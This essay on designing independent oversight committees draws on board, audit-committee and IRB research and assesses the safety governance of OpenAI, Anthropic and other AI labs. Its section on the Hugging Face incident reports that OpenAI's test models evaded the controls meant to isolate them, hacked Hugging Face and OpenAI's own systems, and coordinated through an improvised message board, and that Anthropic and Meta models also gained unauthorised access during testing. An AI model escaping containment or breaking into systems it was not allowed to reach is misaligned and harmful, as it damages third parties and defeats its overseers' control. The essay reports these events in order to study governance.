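Romano is a fierce critic of the Act and wanted Congress to make these rules optional. Counting studies this way can also be misleading, since a small study may find nothing simply because it is small. Still, ten out of 16 is a poor record for a rule that Congress imposed on every listed company. The review provides little evidence against having a majority of outsiders, because it mainly examined whether full independence adds any benefit beyond that.

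Some of the studies found that a financial expert on the audit committee made more difference than full independence. In one, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha found that companies with such an expert were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. Well-run companies might attract experts, so the researchers checked whether companies with an expert also had better operating results. Those companies did not, which makes it more likely that the experts themselves helped, though a company can have poor results and honest accounts. Congress required full independence but not expertise. A company without a financial expert on the committee only has to say so and explain why.

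### Where outsiders helped and where they did harm

Companies choose their directors, so separating cause from effect is as hard here as it is with hospital boards. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading many of the studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what those directors then do.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas avoided much of this problem in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). Between 1999 and 2003, Congress and the stock exchanges introduced rules that forced some companies to appoint more outsiders, while others already complied. Because the companies affected had to make the change, it was less likely to be a response to their performance. The researchers compared companies' performance in 2000 and 2005.

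They also measured how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, using the number of stock analysts who forecast its profits, how much those analysts disagreed, and how wrong their forecasts turned out to be. They rated a company as easier to understand if it had many analysts making similar, accurate forecasts.

On average, adding outsiders made no clear difference, but it had opposite effects at different companies. The table gives Tung's summary of what was associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors, which probably means ten percentage points, or one seat on a board of ten.

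| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies that were easiest to understand | Quarter that were hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q (market value compared with the cost of replacing the company's assets) | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

These results fit the theory well, but the effects are implausibly large. One new director is unlikely to reduce a company's value by 16%. The direction of the effects is more credible, because it was the same on all three measures and didn't change when the researchers controlled for industry and company size.

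Tung raises two other doubts. Companies can influence analysts' forecasts through the guidance they give, so the information cost partly depends on management. Directors can also ask for documents that analysts never see, so a company may confuse analysts without confusing its board. The second point is encouraging for anyone designing a committee, because it means a company can make itself easier for its overseers to understand.

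Duchin and colleagues found no significant effect of directors' expertise on company performance. This seems to conflict with the audit committee studies, but Duchin and colleagues used broad categories of expertise, such as whether a director was an academic or an executive elsewhere. Knowing how to read accounts is also more likely to help a director oversee a company's accounts than improve its overall performance.

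An AI company about to release a model probably resembles the companies that were hardest to understand, since hardly anyone outside it has used the model. But these figures measure financial performance, and a safety committee that delayed a profitable but dangerous release would look bad on all three measures. The figures are stronger evidence that uninformed directors make poor decisions than that outsiders make a company less safe.

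### Experts who know the chief executive's world

Outside directors may also do little good because they are not very independent. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, whose work Tung describes, studied directors of Fortune 100 companies who had no financial or family ties to management. They classed a director as socially dependent if the director and the chief executive had at least two of these in common: university (attended at about the same time), military service, home region, academic discipline or industry.

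Boards with a majority of conventionally independent directors paid their chief executives no less than other boards did. Where most directors were also socially independent, total pay was $3.3 million lower (the average across the whole sample was $12.8 million). Chief executives were 3.7% less likely to leave when the board was socially dependent. Hwang and Kim checked whether the extra pay was a reward for running a more complicated company, but it was followed by worse results.

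This is a problem for AI safety committees, because an outside AI expert would often share both an academic discipline and an industry with the company's chief executive, and so count as socially dependent. A judge or an epidemiologist would probably pass the test but might not understand the safety evidence. Tung doubts that any rule could cover every tie of this kind, and a rule against shared disciplines would exclude most of the people a committee needs. A mix of outside AI experts and people from other fields seems more sensible, provided those from other fields have help with the technical evidence.

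### Comparing bias with ignorance

A committee needs both independence and knowledge, but a company may have to choose between biased people who understand a model and unbiased people who don't. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how either group can be the better choice.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 10, and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 1. Whether a model is safe or unsafe, insiders read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and outsiders 60%.

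| How the evidence looks | Unsafe models (20) | Safe models (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to insiders | 18 | 8 |
| Safe to insiders | 2 | 72 |
| Dangerous to outsiders | 12 | 32 |
| Safe to outsiders | 8 | 48 |

An informed, unbiased committee would compare the losses from releasing and blocking. For the 26 models that look dangerous to insiders, releasing them all would cause a loss of 180 from the 18 unsafe ones, while blocking them all would cause a loss of 8, so the committee would block them. For the 74 that look safe, the loss would be 20 from releasing and 72 from blocking, so it would release them. The total loss would be 28 per 100 models, or 0.28 per model.

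Suppose the insiders are biased and count the harm from an unsafe model as 1 instead of 10. For the models that look dangerous, they compare a harm of 18 × 1 = 18 from releasing them with a loss of 8 from blocking them, so they still block. For those that look safe, they compare a harm of 2 with a loss of 72, so they still release. They make the same decisions as the unbiased committee, so the real loss is again 0.28.

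If they count the harm as 0.3, releasing the models that look dangerous seems to cause 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 in harm, which is less than 8, so they release everything. The 20 unsafe models then cause 200 in harm, an average of 2.0 across all the models. They switch to releasing everything when they value the harm below 8/18, or about 0.44.

The outsiders value the harm correctly but can hardly tell which models are unsafe. Releasing the models that look dangerous to them would cause a loss of 120, compared with 32 for blocking them. Even for the models that look safe, the loss would be 80 from releasing them and 48 from blocking them. The outsiders therefore block everything, including all 80 safe models, and lose 0.8 per model.

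So the ignorant outsiders do worse than the mildly biased insiders but much better than the strongly biased ones. A company can't easily tell which kind of insiders it has, because both kinds would approve the models that look safe. They would differ only when the evidence looked bad and the company very much wanted to release the model.

The outsiders' results change if they learn to read the evidence better and everything else stays the same.

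| Outsiders' accuracy | What they do | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Block everything | 0.80 |
| 70% | Block everything | 0.80 |
| 75% | Follow the evidence | 0.70 |
| 80% | Follow the evidence | 0.56 |
| 90% | Follow the evidence | 0.28 |

Going from 60% to 70% makes no difference, because the outsiders still don't trust the evidence enough to release a model. The benefit begins at about 71%. A short briefing before each meeting might therefore be a waste of time, but a serious effort to understand the models could help a lot.

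Real outsiders who can't follow the evidence may instead stay quiet, as lay members of IRBs often do, and let the insiders decide. If those insiders are strongly biased, the loss is 2.0 again. Nobody knows the true share of unsafe models, and the harm from a bad release could be far more than ten times the harm from a needless delay.

### Giving outsiders their own view of the evidence

If the committee blocks any model it doesn't understand, the same numbers imply that insiders who count the harm of each unsafe release as 0.3 do much better by sharing what they know. By their own reckoning, staying silent means a loss of 80 per 100 models. If they share their evidence honestly, the committee wrongly blocks eight safe models and releases two unsafe ones, a loss of 8 + 0.6 = 8.6.

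But if the company can release a model unless the committee proves it dangerous, every model is released when the insiders say nothing. They count that as a loss of only 20 × 0.3 = 6, so they prefer to say nothing. A strict committee therefore learns more if the company needs its approval than if the committee has to prove the model dangerous. This partly answers Adams and Ferreira, in whose model the chief executive can keep a project going by withholding information.

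Even when insiders need the committee's approval, they would gain more by making dangerous models look safe than by reporting honestly, so the committee needs direct access to the raw test results and to the people who ran the tests. It also needs its own staff to check the results, much as DSMBs have separate statisticians, because part-time members can't read thousands of pages before a meeting. Some members must also know enough to notice a missing or badly designed test.

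Independence is worth paying for when the outsiders also have what they need to judge models accurately. In the illustration, raising their accuracy from 60% to 90% saves, per model reviewed, 0.52 times the cost of needlessly blocking a safe model. If that cost is $10 million, the saving is $5.2 million per model, which would pay for many staff.

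## Checking whether a committee works

A company that gives its outside members staff and raw data will want to know whether their decisions improve. Medicine has little experience measuring this. The National Research Act of 1974 required IRBs for research funded by the US health department, but in 2023 GAO found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRBs protect participants.

The agencies' inspection results depend on how they inspect. Between 2010 and 2021, OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in 52% of its routine inspections (about 15 of 29), while the FDA's rate of serious violations was 4%. OHRP's figure includes less serious breaches, and the agency says it reviews more studies than the FDA does and sits in on a board meeting.

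Neither figure measures how safe participants were. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advised HHS until 2025, said that inspectors rarely fault a board for approving a study whose risks outweigh its benefits. It said they concentrate on things that are easier to check, such as minutes and quorums (SACHRP 2023).

### What the government and researchers have done

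GAO's complaint was an old one. In 1998 the health department's inspector general urged officials to work out performance measures with IRBs, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. While revising the Common Rule, officials considered a national database of adverse events, which are medical problems that participants have during a study, whatever the cause. OHRP thought it could help compare boards, but the government dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be comparable. Their doubts were reasonable, because more participants will die in cancer trials than in questionnaire studies, however careful the board is.

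After GAO's report, OHRP asked SACHRP how to define and measure an effective IRB. SACHRP borrowed a definition from earlier research: an effective IRB has well-trained members with the right expertise who deliberate carefully, protect participants and don't burden researchers needlessly. This mostly describes how a board behaves, and a board could do these things well and still miss a danger. SACHRP recommended more money for inspections, training and peer review, while admitting that these were "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It also wanted grants for research into better measures.

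OHRP and the FDA set up a working group in October 2023, and OHRP sought comments from 21 other federal agencies and departments. By June 2024 GAO considered its recommendation only partly addressed. HHS abolished SACHRP on 31 March 2025, and that spring OHRP shrank to about ten staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to Public Citizen. The official effort seems to have stalled. In July 2026 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures was still asking the FDA, in its policy brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, to bring people together to develop ways of assessing IRBs.

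Outside government, the main effort is the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), which specialists in research ethics and oversight launched in 2018. One of its projects is a system of precedents, so that a board can see how other boards decided similar cases. This could make decisions more consistent, but a bad precedent would spread a mistake.

The AEREO consortium says that researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review thoroughly and its benefits very little (*The Problem*). Part of the reason is that the harms a board prevents usually leave no evidence. Another reason, according to Fernandez Lynch (2024) in *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness*, is that governments tend to respond to a scandal with a plausible fix and collect data later, if at all, whereas doctors are supposed to test a treatment before they adopt it.

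### What existing measures cover

GAO's conclusion that IRBs have no validated measure of how well they protect participants rests partly on three papers. Abbott and Grady reviewed the empirical research on IRBs in 2011, and Nicholls and colleagues reviewed studies of the quality and effectiveness of ethics review in 2015. In 2020, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues analysed the checklists and other instruments that organisations use to rate ethics review.

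Most existing measures cover procedure. A board can record how many of its staff have passed a certification exam, whether its consent forms contain every required element, and how long researchers wait for an answer. For example, the Icahn School of Medicine's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) gives a median of 60 days for a new study that needed a full board meeting and 36 days for one that qualified for expedited review. These figures help researchers plan studies, but as AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* points out, speed does not show whether a review achieved its purpose.

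SACHRP went through the possible standards and ran into the same difficulty. Training is easy to measure, but a well-trained member may be too overworked to review a study properly. Participants can describe how researchers treated them, but most know little about the IRB. The most relevant standard was whether a board's decisions are reasonable, which would include giving reasons and explaining any departure from earlier decisions. SACHRP thought this would be very difficult to measure consistently.

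### Sending one study to many boards

Researchers can at least measure whether different boards reach the same decision. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) sent the same application to 12 British research ethics committees, whose members didn't know that other committees had it. The proposed trial would compare two common practices, stopping and continuing milk feeds during premature babies' blood transfusions. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

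Nine committees approved the trial, and three refused it because of the opt-out. Eleven asked for changes, each to between one and seven documents. The researchers needed 164 words to answer one committee's queries and 5,227 to answer another's. Decisions took 4 to 33 working days from the meeting, not counting the time the researchers spent replying.

England's Health Research Authority runs the country's health research ethics committees, and also sends real applications to several of them as an exercise. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and 20 reviewed a study of boxes meant to help babies sleep more safely beside their parents. No committee approved either study outright. Most gave a provisional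 opinion, which asks for changes or more information, and the rest refused approval.

| Study | Approved or provisional | Refused | Chance that two committees picked at random would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 15 | 5 | 39% |

The last column comes from counting the pairs of committees that disagreed. Twelve committees make 66 pairs, and in 27 of them one committee approved the feeding trial and the other refused it. For the herbal medicine trial, the figure is about what we would expect if each committee had decided by tossing a coin.

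These figures probably overstate how often boards disagree. Gale and colleagues deliberately included the contentious opt-out and refused to drop it. In the two English exercises, the committees couldn't question the researchers, who might have answered some of the objections. Boards agreed more about a less contentious study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, which followed one improvement study at 14 American hospitals, reports that all 14 sites got approval without having to revise the plan. Even so, two boards held a full meeting while 12 used expedited review, and only 11 sites had to document participants' consent. Approval took 14 days on average, but the hospitals' own researchers had taken 45 days to apply, so the boards were not the main cause of delay.

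Committees disagree even more about what is wrong with a study. Trace and Kolstoe found 130 different subjects in the minutes on the herbal medicine study, and only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. They scored each committee by the share of its concerns that most other committees had also raised. Only one of the 47 scores was above 50%, and the averages for the three studies were between 23% and 35%. The minutes often didn't make clear why similar discussions had ended in different decisions.

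### Why disagreement doesn't show who was right

Variation between boards shows that their decisions are unreliable, because the result depends partly on which board reviews the study. It also sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. If there is one right answer about the opt-out, at least three of the 12 British committees got it wrong, and the number could be nine, since the majority may have been mistaken.

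Agreement between boards doesn't prove good judgement either, since two boards that approve everything will never disagree. Trace and Kolstoe's score has a similar weakness, because a committee would score lower for being the only one to notice a real danger.

There may also be no single right answer. SACHRP argued that different boards can justifiably reach different conclusions about the same study if they give more weight to different ethical principles. One board might give priority to parents' explicit consent, and another to the babies who would benefit from better evidence. This defence works less well for questions of fact. Whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack is mostly a factual question, while whether to release it also depends on values. An AI safety committee should therefore record its factual findings separately from its decision, so that a later reviewer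 can see which of the two was in dispute.

### Seven checks

No single measure can show that a committee works, but several imperfect ones can reveal different kinds of failure.

| Check | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals changed, delayed or blocked | Whether the committee affects anything | Demand trivial changes, or submit plans with an obvious flaw for the committee to remove |
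| Time spent per decision | Whether members had time to examine the evidence | Hold longer meetings without looking any harder |
| Recorded dissent | Whether members feel able to disagree | Settle arguments in private, or arrange a token vote against |
| Problems first learned of from outside | What the committee's own sources miss | Discourage outside reports, or classify them as minor |
| Parallel review by a second panel | How far a decision depends on who made it | Choose a like-minded panel, or let the two panels confer |
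| Planted test cases | Whether the committee catches a known danger | Warn the members, or plant only easy cases |
| Later comparison of decisions with incidents | Whether members judge risks accurately | Make vague predictions, or define "incident" narrowly |

The right-hand column matters because people change their behaviour once they know what is being measured. SACHRP compared this to schools "teaching to the standard". If a company paid its committee a bonus for each plan it changed, the committee would have a reason to make unnecessary changes. It is therefore better to use these checks to decide what to investigate than to reward anyone for the results.

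The time a committee spends on each review is one figure that needs investigating. An English committee typically sets aside about 45 minutes for each study. If an AI safety committee spends ten minutes on a 300-page file, its members must either have done most of the work beforehand or not have done it. Long discussions can also be spent on minor points. Twelve of the 20 committees that reviewed the sleep boxes commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or titles.

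Dissent and unanimous votes are both more informative if each member writes down a provisional decision and the main reason for it before the meeting. After a unanimous vote, the notes show whether everybody agreed from the start or some members changed their minds. If the outsiders always give way to the insiders, somebody should find out why.

Somebody also needs to check the counts. GAO found 96 organisations that had reported identical numbers of studies for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. OHRP took this to mean that the boards had reviewed equal numbers. But one organisation with eight boards told GAO that it had entered the combined total for each one. This looks like carelessness rather than cheating, but it made the organisation's total eight times as high as it should have been.

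### When a committee never blocks anything

Suppose that three companies each draft 100 plans, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans that staff fix before submitting them, because they expect hard questions | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Dangerous plans that staff fix because the committee demands it | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Plans the committee blocks | 0 | 0 | 15, of which 3 are dangerous |
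| Dangerous plans that go ahead | 20 | 2 | 17 |

Neither A's committee nor B's has blocked any plans, but A's is idle, while B's prevents 18 of the 20 dangers. C's committee looks the strictest of the three but achieves little, because it mostly blocks the wrong plans.

Counting the changes each committee demands would distinguish A from B, but it would miss 12 of the 18 successes of B's committee, which happened before the committee saw anything. A company could find some of these by keeping the first draft of each plan and comparing it with the version staff submitted. It would still have to ask the staff why they made the changes, since they might have fixed the problems without a committee.

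### Testing what the committee notices

Parallel review and planted cases come closer to measuring protection, because they test whether a committee notices danger.

In a parallel review, a second panel examines a random sample of the same files without knowing what the first one decided. The overlap between their lists of problems gives an estimate of how many both panels missed. Suppose the first panel found 12 serious problems in those files, the second found 10, and six are on both lists. The first panel found six of the second panel's 10 problems, so it seems to catch about 60% of them. If its 12 problems are 60% of the total, there are about 20. Together the panels found 16, so they missed about four. The number missed will be higher if both panels tend to overlook the same things, as they might if they have similar training or get their information from the same executives.

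Panels should not know which files are part of the comparison. In the English exercises the committees did know, and some seemed to overcompensate while others had curiously little to comment on.

A planted case goes further, because the person who prepares it knows what is wrong with it. GAO's 2009 undercover test was a hostile version, but a company can plant cases with the members' agreement. Someone outside the company could take the results of a model known to be dangerous, change its name, leave out one essential test and put the file on the agenda. Members would agree when they joined that this might happen occasionally, and the person who planted the file would tell them before anyone acted on the decision.

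General consent of this kind would avoid a weakness in the British study. Gale and colleagues could use only committees that had agreed in advance to such an exercise, and 61 of the 88 that the authority asked did not agree. Those that volunteered may have been more confident in their work. Committee staff can also easily discover a test. In the British study, administrators at four committees recognised the duplicate application and had to keep the secret from the members.

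A few successes prove little, because a committee that catches only 80% of serious and fairly obvious dangers would still catch five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single miss is much more informative, and the company should find out whether the members failed to read the file, failed to understand it or stayed quiet.

### Learning from incidents

Outsiders sometimes discover that a committee is failing before insiders do. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Officials investigated and found problems far beyond that study, including failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Lisa Buchanan, then OHRP's director of compliance, said officials saw that "this whole institution has issues."

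A committee can keep a list of serious problems and note who found each one first. If customers, journalists or outside researchers were first to find seven of the ten problems in a year, the committee's own sources are poor. A low share of problems found by outsiders is harder to interpret, because outsiders may have had no way of seeing the problems.

One bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. SACHRP pointed out that an IRB's job is to decide whether risks are acceptable, so some participants will come to harm in studies that a board was right to approve. A fairer test is whether members estimate risks accurately across many decisions. If a committee approves 50 releases and estimates a 2% chance of a serious incident for each, it should expect about one incident. If there are six, and they didn't have a common cause, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation and the committee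 should assume it has been underestimating the danger.

This only works if members write down their estimates, and what would count as a serious incident, before the release. It also can't detect excessive caution, because no one can observe whether a blocked model would have been harmless. A rival's release of a similar model might provide some evidence, although the rival may have better safeguards.

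## The safety committees AI labs have now

At OpenAI, an internal group assesses how dangerous a new model is, the chief executive decides whether to release it, and a committee of directors from outside management can overrule that decision. At Anthropic, an outside trust chooses most of the board. Neither arrangement has a long record, and most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies, their critics and one court trial.

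### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs, and leadership can approve or reject its advice. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the final decision on release belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative.

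The group should be well informed, since its members can ask the people who built the model. It has little independence of any other kind, because its members work for OpenAI and advise executives who can affect their careers.

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it made the group an "independent Board oversight committee", according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The update named four members: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Altman was not among them. The committee could delay a release, but it shared this power with the full board, where Altman still had a seat.

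The committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and 26% of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public.

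OpenAI's safety committee now belongs to the foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe the board's meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits.

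OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which makes it more like an IRB, which can refuse a study, than a DSMB, which can only give advice. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether starting a risky training run would need approval. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the agreement, though it promised in August to revise the document. An employee who read the current version, from April 2025, would learn that leadership could reject safety advice, but not that the committee could halt a release.

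### The overlapping boards

The committee is weaker on independence of appointment. Its members are directors of the foundation, and in early September 2026 nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. One of the nine was Altman, who had left the committee but was still a foundation director. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

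Even a director with no personal stake in OpenAI helps to run a charity that has one. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's shares at close to $200 billion. If a delayed release reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Under the agreement, directors must ignore shareholders' profits in safety decisions, but they will still know what the foundation could do with the money.

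The coalition also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critical of OpenAI, D'Angelo also owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These ties don't show that D'Angelo has favoured a release. But recusal would be a poor remedy for them, because a large customer or supplier has an interest in nearly everything OpenAI does.

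The October 2025 agreement gave the foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and put him on the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

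Christiano looks like a very good appointment in terms of knowledge. He can follow the technical evidence and, in the foundation's words, has been "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He once worked for the company he now oversees and probably knows some of the people whose work he reviews. But five years is a long gap by the standards of most conflict-of-interest rules, and a committee that barred everyone with such a history would have few experts left. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors now serve solely on the foundation's board.

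Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will withdraw, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal appears to cover only his government work, since he would have almost nothing to do on the safety committee if it applied there too. The ban on evaluating any model is sensible, because otherwise a director of OpenAI's parent organisation could be testing rival companies' models for the government.

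### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

The two delays are more than many oversight committees can show, and Kolter testified about them in court. But he was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not published when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what changed as a result. Nobody can tell whether two delays is a lot without knowing how many models the committee reviewed.

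He also described the delays as "requested." If the company agreed each time, the committee has never tested whether executives would follow an order they didn't want to follow. They may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

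For anyone designing a committee, the decisions OpenAI made before its models attacked Hugging Face matter more than the technical details. Not For Private Gain has compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. As early as May, a team noticed AI agents on separate tasks communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to tests of the models but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI was not running monitors that read the models' reasoning during these tests, and it reportedly took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

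Nobody outside OpenAI knows what part the safety committee played. It may have heard about the earlier warnings and accepted them, or it may have heard nothing until the attack became public. If the members knew and did nothing, the problem was their judgement, but if nobody told them, the problem was the flow of information and replacing them would not help. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation, which is awkward if the investigation has to cover the committee's own conduct.

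The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped here, because OpenAI was only testing the models. The committee can also require other safety measures, so it might have been able to stop the tests, but only if it had heard about the problem in time. The company resumed the tests only ten days after staff linked the activity to them, and a committee that meets once a month could easily have no meeting in that time. Trial monitoring boards face the same risk and can call extra meetings, but they also have a statistician outside the sponsor's management who can alert them.

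The incident is weak evidence against OpenAI's form of governance in particular, because models from Anthropic and Meta, which oversee safety differently, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. The coalition considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three.

### The complaint about staff

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee doesn't have the staff to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone is assigned to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the coalition says the known hires work on grants and general operations. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the company must provide, free of charge, the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs.

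This is the view of a group that campaigns for tighter control of OpenAI, and a lack of public evidence of staff doesn't prove that there are none. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the complaint directly. The closest reply is testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI also said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee, which would have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

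OpenAI's position is reasonable for research, since a second laboratory inside the foundation would be wasteful. It is less convincing for oversight, because it leaves the committee dependent on the people whose work it checks. A few analysts who report to Kolter and can read the raw test results would cost little by OpenAI's standards.

### The board that fired its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the company. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

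OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make the staff work for his replacement or make investors accept the decision. Formal authority depends on other people's willingness to comply. A university researcher who ignores an IRB's refusal risks losing federal money and a career, whereas OpenAI's employees and investors could threaten to take their work and money elsewhere.

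A safety committee's veto need not fail in the same way. An independent review found that the chief executive's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety. Employees would also find a month's delay to a model much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive. A committee that explained a specific danger might win many of them over, whereas the board issued a short public statement that gave them little to support.

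The directors' departure may have a longer-lasting effect than Altman's return, because anyone who joins the safety committee now knows that directors left the board after defying OpenAI's chief executive. The 2025 agreement gives the committee power over releases, but none of the commitments that Not For Private Gain lists protects a member's seat after an unpopular decision.

Another test may come if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it is reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner. The coalition wants the company to confirm that the committee will keep its rights after the sale.

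### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. It is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. The trust doesn't review models itself. To stop a release they thought was dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule management.

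The arrangement now has to fit a public company. Anthropic filed *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with US regulators on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker's report on the prospectus. If they vote together, the other shareholders can't outvote them, and they can choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't appoint.

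The trust's four appointees can still outvote the founders' three, but only if all four agree. A chief executive who wanted to win a disputed vote would therefore need to persuade only one of the trust's appointees.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure is difficult to change because several groups must agree.

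The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders who care about safety may well choose trustees who do too. But if the founders changed their minds, the trustees they had chosen might tend to agree with them.

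The larger gap concerns individual releases. Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Anthropic may have internal rules that cover this, but investors would expect a prospectus to state who can stop the release of the company's main product. The trust has also never had to act publicly in a serious dispute with management, so there is no public evidence comparable to Kolter's testimony or the events of 2023 by which to judge it.

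### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large labs seem to rely mainly on their own executives. Google DeepMind has described internal safety councils run by its staff, and the frameworks that Microsoft and Meta published in early 2025 left release decisions to company leaders. These accounts may be out of date, but none describes a committee of outsiders with a veto.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of those at its parent company, Alphabet. Either company could give a safety committee binding powers, but its controlling shareholders could elect a board that revoked those powers. An independent committee might be more secure at Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder.

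The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft have called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their support for the idea doesn't commit either company to a particular arrangement.

The table rates the three bodies that have enough public detail to judge.

| Kind of independence | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
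|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Low: members are company leaders | Medium: no executives, but some business ties | High on paper: trustees are outsiders |
| Appointment | Low: the company chooses | Low to medium: most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board | Medium: founders helped choose the first trustees |
| Money | Low: the company employs the members | Medium: the foundation's wealth depends on the company | High on paper: trustees should have no financial interest |
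| Information | Medium: direct access, but through colleagues | Low to medium: company leaders supply most of it | Unclear |
| Authority | Low: leadership can reject its advice | High: it can halt a release | Medium: it chooses most directors but has no known veto over a release |

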